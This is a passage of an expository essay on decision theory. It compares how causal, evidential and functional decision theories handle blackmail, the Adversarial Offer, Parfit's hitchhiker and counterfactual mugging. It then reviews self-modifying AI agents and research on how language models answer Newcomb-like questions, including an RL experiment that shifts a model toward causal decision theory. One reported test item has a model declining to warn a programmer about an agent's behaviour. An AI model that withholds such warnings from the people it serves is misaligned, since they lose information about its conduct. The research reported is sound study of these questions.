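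The cases should be divided by whether the forecast tracks her, not by whether it turns out to be correct. Once she has the letter, the blackmailer must have predicted that she would pay, so the forecast is correct if she pays and incorrect if she refuses. Since her act determines whether the forecast is correct, she can't choose one act for the case where it is correct and another for the case where it isn't. Soares agrees that tracking is what matters.

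Suppose the forecast tracks what she would do with probability 99.95%, and otherwise the blackmailer threatens her whatever she would do. Under FDT, refusing costs $1,000,000 in 0.05% of cases and nothing in the others, an average of $500, so she refuses. A follower of CDT can divide the cases the same way. But when she imagines refusing in the case where the forecast tracks her, she assumes the program is still running, so she pays in both cases. Soares thinks she is imagining a contradiction. She can answer that the program is running, and that a theory that requires her to suppose otherwise doesn't describe her situation.

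Another argument is that she can't be sure the threat is real. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post relays it from a commenter called dxu, who argues that the outcome of some decision problems depends on something that never happens. To make a forecast, the blackmailer has to consider how the target would respond to a threat, whether or not the blackmailer makes one. The person reading the demand could therefore be the real target or only a hypothetical one in the blackmailer's reasoning. She is almost certainly real if she pays, but if she refuses, she is probably hypothetical and her refusal has spared the real target from the threat.

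Schwarz replies that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. A similar exchange follows *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. One participant argues that whether the situation in Bomb ever occurs depends on the agent's policy, and that a predictor can evaluate her algorithm on observations nobody ever makes. Another replies that anything that happens to an agent is real by definition. The target can accept dxu's argument only if she believes that her present choice determines whether she exists. That claim is at least as controversial as the counterfactual the argument was meant to support.

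The argument is easier to accept if the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation of the target, because then there is a second reader. But in that case a follower of CDT may refuse too. Suppose the simulated reader cares only about the real target's money, and the real target reads the threat only if the simulated reader pays. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent that expects to pay should think it equally likely to be either reader. Refusing saves the real agent $100 million if the agent is the simulation, and costs an extra $50 million if it is real. The agent therefore refuses, based only on the ordinary causal effects of its choice.

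In Mechanical Blackmail, the same reasoning gives two stable answers. If a target expects to pay, refusing gives her an even chance of saving $1,000 and an even chance of losing an extra $999,000, so she pays. If she is confident that she will refuse, she infers that she is almost certainly the simulation. Paying would then cause the real target to receive the threat, refuse, and lose $1,000,000, so she refuses.

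If the blackmailer forecasts without a simulation, FDT needs some other link between the forecast and the target's algorithm to recommend refusing. MacAskill notes that someone could predict choices in Newcomb's problem from nationality alone, if Scots tended to take one box and the English two. FDT would most naturally treat this as a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that result. By the same reasoning, a target who follows FDT should pay a blackmailer who forecasts from nationality, since changing her algorithm's output would not change her nationality. She would refuse an equally accurate blackmailer who forecasts by working through her reasoning.

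MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which of these blackmailers she faces. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different algorithms if it means the same. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret the predictor's outputs. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators depend on the same underlying function, whatever people take the sign to mean. That reply may be enough for calculators, but not for a blackmailer who has only a rough impression of the target's character. FDT still has no rule for that case.

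## When should the evidence carried by an offer count?

A follower of CDT keeps her $1,000 when the termite letter comes because she gives no weight to what her choice is evidence for. For the same reason, a seller who can predict her moderately well can make money from her.

### Two boxes for sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case called the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her to leave. If he predicted that she would buy box 1, only box 2 holds money, and if he predicted that she would buy neither, both boxes do. His predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this.

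Any box she takes holds money only if the seller predicted wrongly, so her expected gains are:

Buy a box: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Decline: $0

She declines under EDT. She also declines under FDT, because what the boxes hold depends on a forecast of what her algorithm returns.

Under CDT, she uses the same probabilities for the boxes whichever act she is considering. Let p1, p2 and p0 be her probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 holds money if the prediction was box 2 or neither, and box 2 holds money if it was box 1 or neither. Therefore:

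Pr(money in box 1) + Pr(money in box 2) = (p2 + p0) + (p1 + p0) = 1 + p0

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. She calculates that buying that box has an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. She buys it and loses 25 cents on average. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, because CDT lets her treat a choice she has already made as evidence.

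The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If the predictions were right only 51% of the time, the seller could put in $2.02 instead of $3. The buyer would still expect a profit of at least a cent, but would lose about a cent on average.

A causalist can answer that anyone who declines is passing up an expected profit. If the seller's mistakes are spread evenly, they should think each box 87.5% likely to hold $3. Since the contents are fixed, they would then gain more than $1.60 on average by buying one. Two-boxers give the same reply in Newcomb's problem, but they only miss out on a prize, whereas the buyer hands money to someone who set out to take it.

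In both the termite letter and the Adversarial Offer, the agent's choice is evidence about something she can no longer affect. The termite sender's forecast helps determine who gets a letter, but it doesn't affect any house. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller makes everyone the same offer, and the forecast determines which boxes hold money. Buyers therefore do worse than decliners when we count everyone who faces the scheme. People who pay the termite sender, however, come out ahead only if we leave out the homeowners who never received a letter.

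### Paying to cancel the sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier stage. The seller makes the prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A follower of CDT already knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday. Like an onlooker, she expects that purchase to lose her $0.25 on average, so she pays the $0.20. She has lost money for certain, although she could have declined both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

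An agent who followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the trouble comes from how she will reason on Tuesday.

Followers of EDT also pay to escape their own later choices, as the homeowner does when she buys a spam filter. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant this and list the termite letter among the cases where EDT is inconsistent over time. They consider the causalist's inconsistency worse, because the seller has already made the prediction and the buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday that would justify a change of view. By contrast, the homeowner changes her mind when a letter arrives, and a two-boxer would have paid to become a one-boxer only until the predictor examined her.

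### What causalists can say

Some causalists might deny that anyone could predict them well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. Over about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who had the source code of a deterministic program could predict that program perfectly.

An agent could defeat the original scheme by tossing a coin to choose a box, if the seller couldn't foresee the result. But CDT never ranks the coin above both boxes, so an agent can follow the theory and never toss one. The seller can also threaten to empty both boxes if he sees a coin. Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help either, because neither box passes it and nor does declining. A buyer who has decided on one box would rather have the other, and one who has decided to decline would rather buy.

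A causalist could instead follow the plan she would have committed to before her first decision. She would then turn down the cancellation on Monday, but following the plan changes nothing if the sale is her only decision. It also makes her choices depend on trivial details. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Because her first decision comes before the scan, she should take one box, whereas she should take both if she had no decision to make about the peppermint.

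Oesterheld and Conitzer also discuss an amendment that gives the buyer several sets of probabilities instead of one. In one set box 1 is probably empty, in another box 2 is probably empty, and there may be others. She judges each purchase by the set that is worst for it. She then declines to buy, and she can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about the Frustrater, a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that she would take one box, it put all the money in the other, and if it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each. Under CDT, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more, which is better than the envelope. An agent who follows CDT therefore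 takes a box and usually finds it empty.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, lets her choose beforehand between this game and a room where she gets $35. A follower of CDT takes the $35, even though she could enter the game and pick up the $40 envelope. Spencer argues that a perfectly rational agent would never need to protect herself from her own next choice in this way. But he doesn't think it is always irrational to lose money over a series of choices. In a pair of bets he describes, a follower of CDT may accept a guaranteed loss of $15 when she could have had a guaranteed gain of $25, and he finds each choice reasonable when she makes it.

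In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) proposes valuing present and future acts in the same way. This solves Spencer's problem, but Rothfus shows that it doesn't prevent similar problems in general.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that the envelope appeals to us because it is safe. He uses a version of CDT in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for instance by squaring that chance. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected her to take the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box, then each box is worth $31.25 to her, so she takes the $40 envelope. Because she can foresee this, she also enters the game instead of settling for $35.

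Caution helps much less with the Adversarial Offer. By the same squaring rule, buying a box with an even chance of holding $3 is worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3, or −$0.25, so she declines. But as she becomes surer that she will decline, she becomes surer that both boxes are full, and buying becomes attractive again. If the seller's mistakes are spread evenly and she keeps deliberating until her expectations settle, she has only about a 5% chance of declining.

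### The driver in the desert

EDT does well in the Adversarial Offer because the buyer's choice is still evidence about what is in the boxes when she makes it. In other offers, the agent receives the benefit first and decides whether to pay afterwards, when her choice is no longer evidence about anything she cares about.

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. Yudkowsky and Soares give it the same stakes as the termite letter. A traveler is dying in the desert, and her death would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The traveler is now in the city, at the cash machine.

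Under CDT she keeps the money, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. She also keeps it under EDT, because she already knows she is in the city, so paying would cost her $1,000 and give her no further evidence about whether the driver rescued her. A traveler who follows either theory can foresee this while still in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her there.

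Suppose the driver is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, and rescues everyone who seems honest. The expected losses are:

Payer: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Refuser: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

The figure for a traveler who would pay happens to equal the expected loss of a homeowner who would pay an infallible sender in the termite case, when the rumor has a 1% chance of being true. But the homeowner could cut her expected loss to $10,000 by being someone who would refuse, because homeowners who would refuse are no more likely to have termites, whereas travelers who would refuse are far more likely to die.

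This is why agents whose decision procedures lead them to refuse the termite letter can still pay the driver. An updateless traveler compares the two figures above and adopts the policy of paying. Under FDT, she reasons that if her algorithm returned "refuse" in the city, the driver would probably have left her behind. In both problems she counts whatever depends on a forecast of her choice, which includes the rescue but not the termites.

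EDT recommends the opposite in both cases. An agent who follows it pays the termite sender, who does nothing for her, but refuses to pay a driver who would have saved her life only if she was likely to pay.

Being a payer is the better policy even if the driver is only slightly better than chance at reading people. If the driver is equally accurate about payers and refusers, that accuracy needs to exceed only about 50.03%. If the driver can't tell them apart, being a payer no longer makes rescue more likely, and under FDT she keeps the $1,000.

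### The money in plain sight

Many people would pay the driver out of gratitude or because they had promised. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the story has moral overtones and compare it to a version of Newcomb's problem where there is nobody to thank.

In that version both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. She sees that both boxes are full. Under CDT and EDT she takes both, and under FDT and updateless choice she takes only box B.

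If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and an agent who finds box B empty always takes the $1,000, the expected winnings are:

Leaves the $1,000 if both boxes are full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Takes both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The difference is $979,010, the same amount a traveler gains on average by being someone who pays the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares say the two problems are equivalent. They doubt that we should trust intuitions that favor paying the driver but also taking both boxes. They also argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to leave the $1,000, it is rational to act as if one had.

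The comparison can also be used against them. Someone who is sure that the agent should take $1,001,000 when she can see it may conclude that only gratitude or honesty gives the traveler a reason to pay. The dispute about guaranteed payoffs in Bomb also arises here, because the agent can see exactly what she would get from each act.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box if she can't see inside it, because doing so is evidence that it contains the large prize. If she can see inside, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so she takes both boxes. Isaacs and Levinstein use this difference to construct Optional Newcomb. Before the agent chooses, the experimenters tell her that they will reveal what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. The predictor has forecast both whether she will pay and how many boxes she will take.

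A follower of EDT pays the $1 for the same reason she would pay not to look inside the box in Wells's version. If she knew what it held, she would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she would pay up to $979,000.

A follower of CDT wouldn't pay, because she would take both boxes in any case. A follower of FDT wouldn't pay either, because she can leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million.

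In Optional Newcomb, the agent would like to commit herself to taking one box but can't, so she pays a small fee to stop her later self from making a choice she now thinks is bad. Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling for EDT than the Torture case, where John pays to make a red light less alarming. The homeowner has no such reason to pay the termite sender, since no later choice depends on that payment.

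### When the benefit never comes

The traveler who pays the driver is at least alive, but the agent in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is asked to pay after gaining nothing. A perfectly honest predictor tells her that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided that she would have paid $100 on tails. It landed tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100. She had never heard of the deal before, she will never meet the predictor again, and nothing else will happen if she pays.

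Demski's predictor returns every week with the same deal. Nesov's version has only one round, but the policy of paying still has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. A follower of FDT also pays if she applies the formula literally, because she intervenes on her algorithm's output without updating on the coin, and the predictor's decision after heads would depend on that output. Followers of CDT and EDT keep their $100. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the same split, but calls the verdict of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, undefined.

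One commenter defended paying by asking readers to imagine that the coin had landed heads. The predictor would then tell them that they would have received $10,000 if they had been willing to pay on tails. They would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and the commenter held that being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, so that chance is gone.

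A commenter offered a more everyday version of Nesov's problem. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. While you are out, your neighbor Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Should you repay him? Several readers said yes. Others pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want people to do you such favors again. One noted that the commenter hadn't specified whether Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid a loss, which is the feature that matters in Nesov's problem.

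There might also be a predictor who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Nesov's. An updateless agent has to weigh the two. If p is the probability that she is dealing with this other predictor rather than Nesov's, paying is the better policy when:

(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000

That is true if p is below about 33%. Her decision depends on how likely she thought each predictor was before either appeared, so she again faces the difficulty of choosing a prior. She can't dismiss the other predictor merely because she has met Nesov's.

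A symmetrical variant of Nesov's case shows more exactly how the procedures differ. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who pays on both sides makes $9,900 every time. A CDT agent refuses because her payment doesn't cause the $10,000, so she makes nothing. An EDT agent pays, since paying on heads is strong evidence that she would have paid on tails. She refuses in Nesov's original case because paying there would not be evidence of any gain. The variant is a reason to consider what one's choice is evidence for, but it doesn't show that an agent should pay when she would have benefited only in an outcome she knows didn't happen.

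The table shows how each procedure responds, assuming accurate predictors and an updateless agent who compares policies from before any forecast.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT and updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termite letter | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Adversarial Offer | Declines | Buys | Declines |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keeps the money | Keeps the money | Pays |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Takes both | Takes both | Takes one |
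| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

### Telling an offer from a threat

Agents that follow FDT or updateless choice pay the driver but refuse an accurate blackmailer, although each asks for $1,000 and each can mean a difference of $1,000,000 to the agent. A rule of honoring offers and refusing threats could explain this, but it would need a way to tell offers from threats.

In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), Nesov starts from a default, which is what would happen if the other party did nothing. A blackmailer leaves the target with two options that are both worse for her than the default, one of which suits the blackmailer better. In a trade, the other party proposes something better for her than the default. For example, the traveler would have died under the default.

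Nesov doubts that this is a basic feature of the problem. By the time the agent has to decide, the other party has approached her, so she knows that the default didn't happen. She needs a reason to compare her options with the default rather than with some other unreal situation. Otherwise, declining to blow up her car could count as a charitable gift. He hypothesizes that we call a proposal "blackmail" after we have intuitively judged that we shouldn't cooperate. If so, the advice never to give in to blackmail leaves the hard part, deciding which proposals to refuse, to intuition.

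Philosophers who study coercion have faced a similar difficulty. In Robert Nozick's 1969 account, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work since then has focused on how the recipient's situation changes, typically relative to a baseline.

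Choosing the baseline is difficult. Suppose an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does an extra task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick says that when the two baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient prefers, so the slave faces a threat.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is often unstable. The teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) gives his example of a merchant who raises his prices, which makes his customers worse off than before, although he is only making a poorer offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer holds that several baselines are useful and that the right one depends on what is at issue.

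The driver gets the same label under Nesov's default as under Nozick's baseline, and so does the blackmailer. On both accounts, the termite letter isn't a threat, because a homeowner who refuses is as well off as if the sender had done nothing. It isn't much of an offer either, because she gets nothing for her money. The Adversarial Offer is an ordinary offer on both accounts, but the buyer still does better to decline it. So an agent who correctly classified a proposal as a threat or an offer still wouldn't know what to do.

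Nozick wanted to explain when one person coerces another, which matters for blame and for whether a promise binds. An account of coercion can do this well without showing which policy leads to the best outcomes.

### Can a policy do without the distinction?

An agent who chooses policies can replace the labels with a comparison of how the other party treats people who would pay and people who would refuse. Real threats already have such a rule. If d is the payment and D the harm at stake, she refuses when the chance that a refuser gets the threat, divided by the chance that a payer gets it, is below d / D. For a rescue, she should pay if:

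chance that a refuser gets rescued ÷ chance that a payer gets rescued < 1 − d / D

The driver's ratio is 1/99, below the limit of 0.999, so she pays. The two rules come from the same calculation. If the other party can pick out likely payers, being one attracts both threats and rescues, so she refuses threats and pays for rescues. If the other party treats everyone alike, she gives in to a threat whenever the demand is smaller than the harm, and she keeps her money after a rescue.

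Some comments on Nesov's post come close to this. One suggests asking whether the agent wants such people to approach her. If she gives in to blackmail, blackmailers have more reason to look for her secrets, whereas if she trades, merchants have more reason to stock what she wants. Another proposes defining the default as what the other party would do if they thought she couldn't respond to incentives.

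The second test works well on a case where people's intuitions differ. A child is drowning, and a passer-by demands $1,000 from the agent to pull him out. Under this test, the demand is blackmail if the passer-by would have saved the child anyway on learning that the agent never pays, and an offer to sell a rescue if he is indifferent to children and would have walked on.

An updateless agent has to estimate how likely he is to walk on if she doesn't pay, but she doesn't have to settle which word applies. If she values the child's life at $1,000,000 and he always rescues the child when paid, she should be willing to pay even if he is probably bluffing, unless she is more than 99.9% sure that he would help for nothing.

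The estimate is harder if he has shaped his own character with her in mind. The commenter who proposed the test noticed that people can gain from it by making themselves cruel, since their threats would then look like offers. A man who has trained himself to ignore drowning children really will let the child drown if he isn't paid, so an agent who looks only at what he would do now will pay him. A policy of refusing might have kept him from training himself this way if he did it because he expected people like her to pay, but if he was always indifferent, the policy would only have led to the child's death.

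## Would an AI agent correct the fault itself, and what do current models do?

People can make themselves more stubborn or ruthless, but only slowly. An AI may be able to rewrite the procedure it uses to make decisions, so one that noticed a fault could perhaps fix it before anyone exploited it.

### Agents that others can read

The researcher in Evidential Blackmail can read the trading agent's source code, while the sender of the termite letter has to judge a homeowner's character. Soares and Fallenstein argue that problems like Newcomb's arise easily wherever others know how an agent decides and act on their predictions of what it will do. Those predictions don't have to be perfect. In one of their examples, an AI faces a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who understand it well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

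In a prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other player does, so an agent that follows CDT defects. But suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time:

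Cooperate: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defect: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with such a player.

They also doubted that testing alone would reveal faults of this kind. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, set to produce an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. No simulation of the board would have predicted this. A very capable AI would also meet situations that its programmers had never imagined and so had not tested.

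### An agent about to be copied

An obvious objection is that a capable system would try to improve its own decision-making, so programmers could leave the problem to it. Soares and Fallenstein agree that it would fix a good deal. Suppose a program that follows CDT is about to be copied and will then play the prisoner's dilemma above against its copy. If the program changes nothing, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it cooperates with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and the program will get 2. The rewrite causes the better result, so CDT recommends it.

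If the program can rewrite its code only after it has been copied, CDT recommends leaving the code alone. Each program now treats the other's decision about rewriting as something it can't influence, even though identical programs will decide alike. The program's goals haven't changed, but it now works out the effects of its choices from a later point in time.

Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection" because an agent that follows it would sometimes choose to replace it. The replacement always does what would have been best according to the agent's causal model at the moment of the change. A program that makes the change on Monday will do well against a predictor who examines it on Tuesday, but it will still do badly against one who examined it on Sunday, because nothing it does on Monday can affect that predictor's forecast.

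### Retro Blackmail

This gap matters because anyone who keeps an agent's original code can set a problem that began before the agent repaired itself. Soares and Fallenstein's example, Retro Blackmail, uses the virus and the sums from Counterfactual Blackmail, where a researcher threatens the trading agent only if confident that it will pay $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. This time the researcher first obtains the agent's original code and later decides whether to release the virus. In between, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. The researcher knows this, and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will install the patch and whether it will pay.

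An agent that installs the patch does well, because the researcher can tell from the original code that it will do so, expects a refusal and doesn't release the virus. An agent that follows CDT reasons that its decision can't affect what the researcher concludes from an old copy. It therefore sees these possible losses:

| | Researcher expects it to install the patch | Researcher expects it to decline |
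|---|---|---|
| It installs the patch | $0 (no virus) | $150 million (virus, and it refuses to pay) |
| It declines | $0 (no virus) | $100 million (virus, and it pays) |

By this calculation, the patch never helps, and it costs an extra $50 million if the researcher expects the agent to decline. If the agent assigns probability q to the researcher expecting this, installing the patch appears to have an expected cost of q × $50 million.

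Soares and Fallenstein note that q could be 1 every time, depending on how someone draws the causal graph. The agent would then pay $49 million to avoid the patch and later pay the researcher $100 million. It would prefer losing this total of $149 million to the $150 million it expected to lose with the patch. An agent whose code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

The agent would decline the patch even if offered it before the researcher obtained the code, because the researcher reasons about the original version, which no later change to the agent alters. But by CDT's standards, the programmers could prevent this, since they write the original code.

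The researcher does nothing to stop the agent from installing the patch, although consulting an outdated version of the agent may seem like cheating. The agent turns the patch down because, under CDT, it seems too late for the patch to help.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the agent in this argument is idealized, since no real program knows everything about its world and evaluates every option exactly. But they argue that a practical system built to approximate CDT would be approximating an agent with this fault.

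### What an evidential agent would repair

Soares and Fallenstein add that EDT has a similar instability for similar reasons, but they don't work through an example. Evidential Blackmail provides one. Before any e-mail arrives, a trading agent that follows EDT would rewrite itself to refuse to pay. Once it has read the e-mail, rewriting itself would be evidence of a scandal, just as refusing would, so it leaves its code unchanged and pays.

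An agent that follows EDT can repair itself until it learns the news, even if the predictor has already examined it. In Retro Blackmail, it would install the patch because doing so would be excellent evidence that the researcher expects a refusal. In Evidential Blackmail, it could protect itself even after the researcher had taken its code and decided whether to write, as long as it didn't yet know whether an e-mail had come.

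So self-modifying agents that start with different theories would not end up with the same procedure, and each would keep some of the faults it started with. Soares and Fallenstein mention that, if nobody finds a satisfactory theory in time, the AI could work out what decision theory humans would have wanted with more time to think. Its programmers would still have to trust its existing procedure to do that well.

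### What models say about the puzzles

A large language model (LLM) learns how to make decisions through training, not from a decision theory that someone writes into it. Researchers have to discover how it chooses by asking it questions or watching what it does. Its choices can still be easy to forecast, because anyone with a copy of the model can show it the same demand a hundred times and count how often it pays.

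In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. 407 of the questions test understanding and have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing would score 40% on these. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no objectively correct answer.

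In the 2024 results, models that did better on the questions about understanding or on general tests of capability were more likely to take one box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post from early 2026. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models had attitudes more favorable to EDT.

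More capable models might still refuse to pay the termite sender. On many of these questions, FDT and updateless EDT give the same answer as ordinary EDT, so a model can score as an evidentialist and still follow a theory that refuses to pay. The researcher Emery Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, which numbered 17 after leaving out some badly confounded ones. Cooper thinks that EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all agree on 13 of them, so Opus 4.7 was departing from all three. On only two does ordinary EDT disagree with both of the others, as it does about the termite letter. The review *Opus 4.7 Part 1* similarly suggests that models with a better grasp of decision theory are doing something that a choice between EDT and CDT can't quite measure.

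Some of the attitude questions also measure other things. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will behave more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone could answer "no" for reasons unrelated to which theory is right.

Informal tests support the same conclusion as the dataset. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported the result stated in its title. In the forum post from early 2026, all seven newer models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, took one box. When the $1,000,000 prize was reduced to $1,001, only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both.

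The author suspects that models that switch to taking both boxes were never following a principle. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth about $991 on average, and taking both is worth about $1,010. EDT and FDT therefore recommend taking both unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, and CDT recommends taking both at any accuracy. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched. Grok 4 got the same figures and still took one box, which none of these theories recommends at 99% accuracy.

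The models that answered the smoking lesion problem also chose to smoke, which the author takes as a sign that they are closest to FDT, but an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defense would give the same pair of answers. The termite letter would be a better test, because the tickle defense doesn't help there. The author also acknowledges that each model was tested in only a single conversation. Small changes in wording altered the models' stated confidence.

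When asked directly which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 samples, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note from August 2026. If they acted on that answer, they would refuse to pay the termite sender.

### How training can change the answer

The same note shows that training can shift a model's opinions about decision theory without presenting any arguments. The experiment used reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher score, to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model faced a copy of itself in 32 versions of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected, while a lone defector gained 2 points and a lone cooperator lost 1.

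The model answered each version 16 times at every step of training. The experimenters scored each answer by how well it would do, on average, against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against any given opponent, so defectors always score higher than cooperators in a mixed group. The training therefore favors defection, even though everyone gets 1 point if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. In effect, the scoring compares answers as CDT does, by varying one answer while holding the others fixed.

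After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory, in 1,000 samples. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, it answered yes in 0 of 20 samples before the training and 18 of 20 after. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two changed the other way.

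The experimenters chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to observe. They warn that the pressure toward CDT may be much weaker in ordinary training with several agents, and that developers may be able to override it easily. If the effect did carry over to ordinary training, a model would be no more likely to pay the termite sender, but would be more likely to buy a box in the Adversarial Offer or pay an accurate blackmailer.

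### What models choose in a game

A model that endorses a principle may not act on it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preference, the principle it favors when asked without context, from the principle its choices reveal in particular situations. The 2025 post on one-boxing points out that a player facing an unreliable predictor has a reason to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes.

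Kundu and colleagues came closer to observing choices by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and took 10 samples for each decision. When the models were told nothing about similarity, all except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had happened by 60% to 80%.

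The other three didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten samples at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero at higher scores.

Many of the models treated the similarity score, b, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but that doesn't specify what the other player does otherwise. Suppose the other player matches the model's choice with probability b and otherwise defects. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate when b is above 50%. If the other player otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating is still worth 2b but defecting is worth 3 − 2b, so the model should cooperate only when b is above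 75%. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually assumed the other player would otherwise defect.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated because they thought it would earn them more, not out of concern for the other player. At high similarity, up to 96% of the reasoning included the idea that like-minded players will choose alike. But some models also responded to the mere mention of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and one of the Qwen models cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise.

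These choices show that some models treat their own act as evidence about something they can't cause. They don't show whether a model would pay the termite sender, because an agent that follows FDT also cooperates with a close enough copy. The only stakes were also points in a prompt.

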